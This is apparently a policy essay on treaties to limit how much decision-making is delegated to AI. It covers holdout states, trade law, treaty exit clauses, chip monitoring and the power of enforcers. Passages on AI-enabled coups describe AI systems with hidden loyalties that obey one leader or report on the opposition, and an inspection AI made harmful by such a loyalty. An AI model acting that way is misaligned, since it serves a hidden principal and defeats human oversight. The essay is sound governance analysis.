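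Members could cut off access to cloud services and closed models much faster, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how American controls have spread from chips to remote computing. Members could also close their markets to AI services from outside the treaty. That would protect their companies at home, but not in countries that trade with both sides.

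Nobody can take back copied model weights or published knowledge. MIRI proposes forbidding people in member states to teach, fund or otherwise assist prohibited AI research anywhere. A ban on teaching delegation would not work, because delegating to AI takes only a model, ordinary software and a manager willing to stop checking the model's work.

MIRI also proposes rewards for joining, including access to the members' computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries. The Montreal fund is a good precedent for such rewards. But computing power would be an awkward reward under a limit on delegation, because it would give the new member more to gain from breaking the limit.

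### When the holdout is the main supplier or the largest market

The Montreal Protocol started with all the major CFC producers as members. If the United States stayed out of an agreement on delegation, the members would be trying to withhold chips from the country that designs them. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could in theory stop production of new chips. But they would lose the chips as well, and the US government controls American parts and software in foreign chipmaking equipment. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also depend on the United States for their defence.

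The United States has found it difficult to hold even a friendly coalition together. It persuaded Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, but the decision was controversial in Tokyo because Japanese firms rely heavily on Chinese customers, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*. Policy in the main supplier country also changes. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that on 13 January 2026 the United States moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. American sellers want the business, and an embargo lasting decades would have to survive many such decisions.

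If China were the holdout, members would depend on it for materials they need. In October 2025, China announced tighter controls on exports of rare earths, which many electronics and weapons makers need. The next month, China suspended these controls, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. With a holdout like this, trade pressure can also discourage countries from joining, because a small country that trades mainly with the holdout loses more by joining than by staying out.

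### A coalition of middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong under the name Eva B, allows for both superpowers staying out of the agreement at first. The agreement would cover the development of AI but not its ordinary use. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. As a country's research crossed successive red lines, members would jointly move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would also claim a right to use force in self-defence.

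The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. This threshold would protect the first signatories from confronting a superpower alone. The European Union and India would meet it, with roughly 21% of GDP at market exchange rates and 23% of the population. But a company forced to choose between that coalition and the United States, which has a quarter of world output, would have good reason to choose the United States. The United States could also offer members exemptions or threaten them one at a time.

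The proposal relies on growing membership to solve this. Each new member shrinks the outside market, until either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. By its own account, the plan might fail if a superpower believed superintelligence was close, because a government that expects total victory may accept temporary isolation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that middle powers should not cut valuable partnerships and that their best opportunity is in physical and industrial AI.

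The plan would be less urgent if it were adapted to delegation, because a holdout that only delegates more adds to a harm that builds gradually, which leaves time to bargain. The plan would also lose its red lines, because officials at a ministry can stop reading its benefit decisions without any visible change.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies or AI systems, by checking whether their rules and regulators met agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The standards could cover both training and use, but only for civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate even if its army delegated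 fully to AI.

American aviation regulators assess whether other governments supervise their airlines according to international standards. They downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. Regulators could impose this restriction without finding a fault in any particular aircraft. The system works partly because landing rights in the United States are valuable and easy to refuse. A similar certificate for AI would be worth less while large markets remained outside the agreement, and certifiers would have to deal with local officials who protect their own firms.

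### Whether customs could recognise a delegated decision

Under the Montreal Protocol, customs officers could test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a circuit board cleaned with CFCs might contain no trace of them. The protocol's expert panel found that detection would be very expensive for some products and impossible for others. In 1993 the parties agreed in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban on such products was "not feasible".

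Delegation to AI leaves no trace in a product, so customs inspectors cannot tell from a steel beam who managed the steelworks. A loan decision sent over a network does not pass through customs at all. AI has probably contributed by now to almost everything a large economy exports, so a ban on all such goods would amount to a ban on trade.

Importing countries could instead require sellers to prove how they produced their goods or services. The EU assigns a default emissions figure to goods whose producers cannot document their actual emissions. Since 2022 the United States has presumed that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. A member state could similarly presume that no human approves a foreign lending service's loans unless the service produces staff records and accepts audits.

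Such records would expose the crudest cases. If a firm with 20 reviewers sells 50,000 loan decisions a day, each reviewer has under 12 seconds per decision. But a firm that hired 500 people to click "approve" would pass the same test, because each person would have almost five minutes per decision. These checks could catch full delegation in services with a known buyer, but they would help little with goods.

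### What trade law would allow

WTO rules generally forbid import and export bans and require members to treat one another's products alike. The Montreal bans could conflict with both rules, but by 1997 no country had challenged them. The exemption for non-parties that obey the limits probably makes the bans easier to defend, because it makes them depend on a country's conduct rather than its membership. An agreement on delegation would benefit from the same exemption.

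World Trade Organization rules for goods allow exceptions to protect public morals, health and exhaustible natural resources, as long as a government does not discriminate arbitrarily. The rules for services have similar exceptions, including one for public order, and both sets of rules have an exception for essential security interests. No exception explicitly covers keeping people in charge. Members might argue that a machine's unsupervised decision about someone's benefits is a matter of public morals, but that would be harder to argue for a machine that places a supermarket's orders. Governments that restrict chips would rely mainly on the security exception.

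Two cases suggest that such arguments can succeed. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets with an escape route for turtles, although the shrimp look no different. WTO judges objected in 1998 to how the United States applied the ban, then accepted a more flexible version in 2001. In 2005 they accepted that American laws against online gambling from abroad could serve public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated domestic betting on horse races the same way. Treaty members that let their own companies delegate would be open to the same objection.

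The gambling complaint came from Antigua, a Caribbean haven for betting sites. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend $21 million a year in trade obligations to the United States, but it was still seeking a settlement more than a decade later. The WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can now often block the ruling by appealing.

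## The record of withdrawal and escape clauses

Trade measures target states already outside an agreement, but members can become outsiders too. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave, usually after a period of notice. An escape clause lets it suspend an obligation under stated conditions without leaving. The treaties that have a record on this cover weapons, the climate and investment, so they are only analogies for AI. The AI proposals that deal with exit mostly limit the development of AI, not its use.

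### Why the length of notice matters

Suppose a government expects to gain 10 from an agreement that works, but sees a 20% chance that a holdout will pull ahead. If that happens, the government loses 5 for each month it is still bound. With four months' notice, joining is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. With twelve months' notice it is worth −4, so the government stays out. A short notice period therefore attracts members, but it also gives each member less time to prepare for the others' departure.

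Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined the exit terms of 86 international agreements and found longer notice periods where members had more to gain by cheating. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites a related finding by Koremenos that treaties that guard against governments changing their minds later are more likely to have long waiting periods, during which no member may leave. A limit on AI delegation would face both the incentive to cheat and the risk that governments change their minds.

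Long notice periods for withdrawal may not deter states from signing an agreement. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements had them. One explanation is that governments value protection from a partner's sudden exit more than their own freedom to leave. States also preferred the types of clause they had signed before, so familiarity may matter as much as strategy.

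The prospect of exit can also weaken what members promise. In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), states that might leave later cooperate less from the start.

Leaving out the exit clause would not fully solve this. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. But the convention also lets a state leave after some fundamental and unforeseen changes of circumstances. One likely example, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories.

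### Japan and the battleship limits

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Any one of them could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, but it could not end before the last day of 1936. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five it allowed Britain or the United States, which Japan's naval leaders resented. No outsider's behaviour forced Japan to leave; it gave notice in December 1934 after failing to win parity.

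The Japanese navy used the notice period to design the Yamato, a battleship of over 60,000 tons, well above the old limit of 35,000 tons. It began building the ship in November 1937.

Britain, the United States and France had meanwhile signed a new treaty without Japan. Its escape clause let a member exceed the treaty's limits if an outsider did, after informing the other members. In early 1938 Japan refused to reveal what it was building, and the three governments used the clause to raise the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons. This let them respond without ending the treaty, which lasted until war broke out in 1939. But because Japan kept its plans secret, they set the new limit far below the size of the ship it was building. Members of an agreement limiting AI delegation would have even less evidence of what a holdout was doing, because it could stop checking its AI's decisions without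 building anything that outsiders could see.

### North Korea and three months' notice

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons. Article X lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons, but nobody has to approve them.

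North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors doubted its account of its plutonium and asked to see two more sites, it announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the announcement one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, North Korea revived the old notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period was left. Finke notes that many members still do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and UN sanctions followed.

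North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and again in 2003, both times under pressure from inspectors or rival states. The required three months' notice was of little use because North Korea had done much of its weapons preparation while still a member. An agreement limiting AI delegation could at least require a member that suspends its withdrawal to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave. It would be harder to stop a member caught breaching the limits from leaving instead of correcting the breach.

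### Landmines on Russia's border

Russia, China and the United States have never joined the 1997 landmine ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026, each after the required six months' notice. Their governments argued that Russia had become a much greater military threat since it invaded Ukraine, and that their armies needed every available means of defence. The Red Cross and other critics replied that mines have limited military value and that most of their victims are civilians.

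All five states had joined between 2003 and 2012, when Russia was already outside the agreement. They left because Russia had become more dangerous. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so a shared border was not enough to make a state leave.

A state at war cannot leave the treaty until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw, but in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no clause allowing suspension. Several members objected. The withdrawal rule applied to the member with the strongest reason to leave, but did not keep it committed to the treaty.

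Members of a delegation agreement would probably make the same argument as Finland and Poland if a neighboring country's army let AI choose its targets. They would have much less reason to leave if a supermarket chain in that country delegated its decisions to AI.

### Treaties that lasted without a great power

Many treaties have kept their members despite powerful outsiders. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal. The United States has never joined the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but no member has left. No country with nuclear weapons has signed the newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and according to Finke, no signatory has withdrawn from it.

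The Paris climate agreement survived the departure of a great power. President Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017, but the agreement allowed no notice in its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the exit took effect in November 2020. The United States could have left sooner by withdrawing from the parent climate convention, which Helfer notes takes only a year and also ends membership in the Paris Agreement. The next president reversed the exit after 107 days. The United States has since begun another withdrawal, but Finke found no other country that had followed.

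Some of these treaties last because they require little. Countries without nuclear weapons have none to give up when they join a ban. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target, and by September 2025 only 57 of 194 parties had submitted the new plans due that February.

Members may also stay in an agreement because they can cheat in secret. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a member, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted. A government that can hide a breach has little reason to alarm the others by leaving. Outside observers can hardly tell a delegated decision from a human one, so a limit on delegation might have few withdrawals even if many members ignore it.

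### How fast a holdout could build a data centre

Finke derives a notice period for withdrawing from a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train AI. The treaty would probably leave the use of today's models unrestricted. In Finke's scenario, NATO's members and China have signed, and a non-signatory that was far behind obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit, but must still build a facility to house them. For signatories to stay ahead, their notice period should end before that facility is ready.

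Finke assumes that the limit roughly matches what one American data centre contributes to training a leading model. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but one developer has completed a leading facility in about four months. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. That is short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's sample of 86 agreements.

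The calculation leaves out the time members need to notice the project. If they discover it two months after construction starts and immediately give four months' notice, the notice expires two months after a four-month project is finished. A 12-month project would still be six months from completion. Finke acknowledges that better monitoring of chips could give earlier warning and that construction may get faster.

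A member planning to leave could also abuse the short notice period. Unless the treaty restricts construction as well, the member could build its data centre openly, give notice when the work was nearly finished, and start training four months later. The other members would then have to catch up with a country whose data centre was already built.

Finke would include a withdrawal clause mainly because of capable states that have not signed, and would recommend leaving it out if there were no such states. The proposed agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing its limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

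### How fast members could delegate again

A member could restore delegation much faster than it could build a data centre. If a supermarket chain's AI already writes the orders and a buyer approves them, the chain can remove the approval step in an afternoon. An army whose drones need an operator's permission to fire might need only a software update to remove that requirement.

This holds only if the systems already exist. A ministry that still processes claims by hand would first have to connect an AI to its records and payments, which could take months or years. Members worried about a holdout would therefore have a reason to install systems capable of full delegation and leave a person in charge of only the last step, which would make the limit very easy to abandon.

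Finke's method does not work here, because a holdout can also start delegating in an afternoon. Notice based on its preparation time would be close to zero, and a promise that anyone can drop the next day gives the other members no protection. It makes more sense to base the notice period on how much a member loses while it waits. In the earlier example, AI capability doubles every four months in the holdout and every six months in the member states. The holdout would be ahead by a factor of 1.26 after four months' notice and by a factor of 2 after twelve. A government might tolerate either gap if the harm builds up gradually, but not if it feared an attack within days. In that case, an escape clause for the armed forces might be safer than a general exit.

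Returning to human control would be much slower. The buyers would have found other jobs, and nobody would have trained replacements. A member that left for six months because of a false alarm might be unable to come back for years, so a short exit from a delegation limit is harder to reverse than the United States' 107-day absence from the Paris Agreement.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

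The gain from leaving first also depends on how members enforce the agreement. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study AI chips with an extra processor that can prove what the chip has been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Members could use such chips to govern AI development and some uses of AI.

In their model, two states have an agreement worth 1 to each of them. If one defects, both race. The winner gets W, and the loser gets nothing. Both get nothing if the race ends in catastrophe, which happens with probability d. A state that has probability p of winning after defecting first gains nothing by doing so as long as

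W × (1 − d) × p < 1

Aarne and Petrie use W = 1.5 and d = 10%, so defecting pays only for a state with a better than 74% chance of winning. Other values give very different thresholds:

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe 5% | Risk of catastrophe 10% | Risk of catastrophe 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

Where the threshold is below 50%, a state would defect even if defecting gave it no head start. Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic. If they valued defeat at 0.3, their threshold would fall from 74% to 68%.

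If chips only report breaches, the other side can see one and respond at once, which keeps the first defector's chance of winning near 50%. But both sides still have unrestricted computing power, so the agreement could collapse into a sudden race. Chips that block forbidden work prevent this. However, if one side secretly finds a way around the rules, its rival remains restricted and the defector's lead grows, so making exit harder for honest members can make cheating more rewarding. Aarne and Petrie conclude that reporting is probably the more stable design unless a state could win or do catastrophic damage within hours.

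As with other chip monitoring, a member could stop human approval altogether without the chips reporting anything unusual.

### Leaving without the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, treats a departing member as a danger in itself. Article XV would let a state leave because of extraordinary events, with 12 months' notice. During that year, the state would have to remove its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or make them permanently unusable, under the other members' supervision. Members could still act against the state after it left if it tried to build superintelligence.

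Some treaty obligations outlast membership. A state can leave the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, one year after giving notice, but IISD's *Energy Charter Treaty Reform* explains that existing investments stay protected for another 20 years. Italy left at the start of 2016, and an oil company still won about €190 million from it in 2022 over a ban on offshore drilling, though a review committee annulled the award in 2025. Investors could bring such cases without their governments' help. Other states would have to confront a state that kept its chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

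Article XV would also defeat the purpose of Finke's clause. A member that leaves because a holdout is catching up needs its chips, and the draft would take them away. Removing the chips makes sense if any racing state could cause a disaster for everyone, but if states fear only falling behind, it could discourage them from joining. A delegation agreement could not copy this requirement, because no inspector could certify that a departing country had become unable to let AI make decisions. It could make a smaller demand, such as keeping human reviewers in hospitals and benefit offices for several years after exit.

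### Company pledges that depend on competitors

AI companies have written escape clauses into their own safety policies. These policies govern the development and release of models and do not require customers to keep a person in charge.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

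In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The 2024 version of the pledge allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Under the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors went ahead.

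The companies have a point, because if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its customers and staff, the world may be no safer. A conditional pledge can also discourage a rival from being the first to drop its limits, since it knows the others will follow and it will gain little.

The objection is that the least careful developer then sets the standard for the rest. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance per year of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one did so in a given year. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of Anthropic's policy, also warned that danger could build up gradually without any single moment that raises an alarm. A fixed promise to pause would at least have provided such a moment.

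Koremenos (2016) argues in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* that notice periods and approval rules keep treaties' exit and escape clauses from disrupting cooperation. The company clauses require neither advance notice to competitors nor outside approval. Each company decides for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards, and it earns money if it decides that it does. Competitors could instead agree to have an independent body confirm the facts and to limit any relaxation of safeguards to what the rival had actually done, much as the naval powers tried to do in 1938.

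## What enforcement against holdouts would require, and the power it would concentrate

An independent body could confirm that a competitor had dropped its safeguards, but it could not make the competitor restore them. Proposals for forcing holdouts to comply include a treaty backed by sanctions and air strikes, plans for sabotage, and a camera worn around every person's neck. The treaty and the sabotage plans concern the development of superintelligence, and the cameras would be used to detect any act that could destroy a society. Each proposal would need adapting to enforce a limit on how AI is used, because none was designed to keep people in charge of decisions.

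### A treaty run by two governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its draft treaty in November 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. They therefore want rules that apply to every country, including those that never sign.

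Under the draft treaty, a developer would have to disclose its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10²² operations, which would take 16 H100 chips about a week. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or train an existing one further with more than 10²³. Governments would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility, update their register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. They would have 120 days to find these clusters under the treaty text, although according to an appendix the smallest are expected to take two years.

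Counting chips would not be enough for long, because algorithms are improving so quickly that a given level of ability needs only about a third as much computing each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years and 14 in six, few enough to escape the treaty. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much stronger or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring conceivable. Inspectors enforcing a limit on delegation would have no similarly short list of people to watch.

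Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states, but members could end that access too. A council of the United States and China would run the treaty by consensus, and according to MIRI's *Summary*, the council might never admit anyone else.

Article XII would let a member act against any state or group if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. Except in emergencies, the member would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

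The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Training Kimi K2.5, a model that people can already download, took nearly six times the permitted amount of computation. A country that never signed could therefore be attacked for training a similar model, though any attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence, but many international lawyers doubt that the right of self-defence covers a danger that may be years away.

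MIRI's researchers expect few holdouts to test the threat of force. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who understood superintelligence would see building it as suicide, and that those who did not would still hesitate to defy a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia. The supplement cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and nobody bombed North Korea after it tested one. The threat is therefore more credible against weak holdouts than against the states most able to build superintelligence.

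### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can restrain each other without signing an agreement. A government has reason to stop a rival from racing for dominance, because it would be in danger whether the rival succeeded or lost control of its AI. It could start with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles. If every government expects this, none has much reason to start racing. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes relations between the AI powers.

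They doubt that a racing state could protect itself. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders or hackers could still damage it. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they want governments to agree in advance on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and admit inspectors. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify it. Scher and colleagues try to supply that verification, but they also rely on the threat of attack.

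Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the scheme invites military escalation. They argue that if companies learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only means of enforcement left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also has a weakness. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize exceeds

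(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 910 when π is 10%, but only about 12 when π is 90%. Nuclear deterrence works because π is low. A state that has lost a race to superintelligence may have no way to retaliate at all.

Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that rivals would sabotage a project before anyone had won. But rivals would then have to recognise the decisive project in time, and they might attack a harmless one by mistake. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nobody knows where states draw their red lines on AI, or how they would respond to an attack on a data centre. Any such attack would also come during an AI race, which Rendall and colleagues expect to make a crisis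 over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Sabotage would do almost nothing to limit delegation. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Kulveit and colleagues, warn that people could lose control through many small, sensible decisions, but those decisions don't come from a single project that could be sabotaged. Hendrycks and colleagues also want attackers to spare data centres that merely run consumer services, and a ministry that let AI decide all its benefit claims would look much like any other customer of such a centre.

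### A camera on everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most coercive design in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers inventions that would by default destroy the civilisation that made them. If such an invention let almost anyone kill millions of people, the police would have to stop every attempt. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. He doesn't propose introducing this system now, and he acknowledges how easily a government could abuse it.

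Bostrom calculated that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. No one appears to have published a price for AI review on this scale, but the AI Security Institute's hacking tests allow a rough update. A run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus. Suppose each tag sends a picture every ten seconds for 16 hours a day, and each picture takes 300 tokens. Each person's tag would then use about 630 million tokens a year, costing between $7.50 and $536. Covering 8.2 billion people would cost between $62 billion and $4.4 trillion a year, or 0.05% to almost 4% of world output. Tags, networks and sound would cost extra. New pictures may also cost more to process than the text of a hacking test, much of which repeats.

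Staffing the system could be a bigger problem than the computing. If each person set off one false alarm a month and an officer needed ten minutes to dismiss it, the system would need nearly ten million full-time officers. Its operators would be tempted to let AI dismiss most alarms, as Anthropic does, passing only about 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts a week to people. They might then let AI decide whom the police should visit. If they did, the government would have delegated one of its most dangerous powers to AI through a system meant to keep people in charge of decisions.

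### How the search grows as the target shrinks

Scher and colleagues list what it would take to find clusters of different sizes:

| H100 chips or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Expected registration | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections |
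| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, undercover purchases |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Undercover purchases, buy-back schemes |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

The search becomes more intrusive further down the table. A satellite can spot a large data centre without watching anyone in particular, but finding 16 chips in an office takes informers and police posing as buyers. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors don't need to search for fewer than 16 chips, because anyone with so few would need years to break the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

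A limit on delegation would have to cover actors with few or no AI chips from the start, since 16 chips can run about 40 agents and someone with none can rent an agent by the hour. Inspectors would also need to know whether a person had actually made a given decision.

Inspectors could test this the way airports test baggage screeners. Airport computers insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of harmless bags to check whether screeners are paying attention, and inspectors could likewise slip faulty orders into the queue of a supermarket chain's buyer. If an attentive buyer catches 80% of them, the chance of missing five in a row is about one in 3,000, so a buyer who missed five would almost certainly not be reading. But the chain could use a second AI to find the planted errors and warn its buyers. It would also have to let inspectors into its live systems, which large companies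 in member states might accept but a holdout would refuse. For a household or a four-person firm, inspectors would need something close to Bostrom's camera, and even that couldn't distinguish reading from staring at a screen.

### What the enforcers could do with their power

The council in MIRI's draft acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres and, apparently, a finding that its own air strike was unjustified. Each would run its own intelligence operation to check the other, but the remaining members would have no vote and would depend for their chips on the two governments with the largest AI industries to protect.

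Scher and colleagues cite the weapons inspections in Iraq as a precedent, and the history of those inspections shows what can go wrong. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over stockpiles of banned weapons that later searches did not find. Both governments had claimed to have credible evidence, which Article XII also requires.

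An enforcement agency could also become dangerous at home. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could do their work. They worry most about AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems whose builders have hidden a loyalty in them, and AI abilities that only a few people can use. An agency that monitored all AI use would need powerful AI of its own and could deny computing power to everyone else. If its director could change the monitoring system's instructions, the system could start reporting on the opposition, and few human officers would be left to refuse or warn a journalist.

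The same argument favours a limit on delegation that covers armies and police, because it would protect citizens as well as neighbouring states.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty they propose, but think the alternative is worse. They write that on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. If they are right, much intrusion may be worth it. The same defence doesn't work for a limit on ordinary delegation, because a supermarket chain that replaces its buyers with AI gains no such power.

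### Ways to restrain the enforcers

The simplest protection is to divide control. Suppose two agencies must agree before anyone can open a monitoring record, and each has a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands. If those chances are independent, the chance that both do is 0.25%. But if each agency recognises 90% of real violations, both will approve action on only 81% of them. The protection also largely disappears if both agencies answer to the same president.

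Inspections could also reveal less to the inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether it was breaking the rules. They call the idea speculative. Both sides would have to trust that AI, and a hidden loyalty of the kind Davidson and his coauthors describe would make it useless or even harmful. Chips could do part of the job by reporting their own activity, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a version that states could not covertly tamper with.

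Another proposal is a shared off-switch, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a way to make their standoff more stable. In the version that Scher and colleagues discuss, the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. This would deter full delegators most, since a ministry without caseworkers could not pay benefits if its chips were shut down. The same dependence would expose them to blackmail and to any hacker who gained access to the switch. Requiring both governments to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger, but a government that was breaking the rules would not give its approval, and a holdout would never install the switch.

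A strong state could also try to convince others that it would not abuse its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It suggests public commitments, changes to government institutions, and rules requiring American AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. Adversaries who believed these assurances would have less reason to attack American AI projects, and perhaps less reason to stay outside an agreement that America led.

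A promise by the United States not to dominate other countries may fail for two reasons. If the government valued domination at 100, for example, and the reputation it would lose by breaking the promise at only 10, a ruthless government could make the promise and break it later. Even a sincere government can lose the next election or change its mind once it has the power.

Partial reassurance may be enough, though, because adversaries are also unsure that AI could give anyone such power. Suppose an adversary would go to war if it saw more than a 20% chance of ruin. It sees a 50% chance that AI makes domination possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain that ability first, and a 90% chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 22.5% chance of ruin, so the adversary would go to war. If American restraint lowered the last estimate to 70%, the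 chance of ruin would fall to 17.5%, and the adversary would hold back. Analysts disagree about how close such fears would bring countries to war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and researchers at RAND, an American think tank, at the low end.

### Preparing for harm instead of preventing access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They think attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands will fail, because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. The attempts would also concentrate power and make everyone depend on a few companies, so a single failure would do more damage. They would rather put the effort into resilience, making society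 better able to withstand and repair harm whoever causes it. For example, a power company that fixes its software is safer whether the attacker is a criminal group, a hostile state or an ownerless agent, and it doesn't need to know which.

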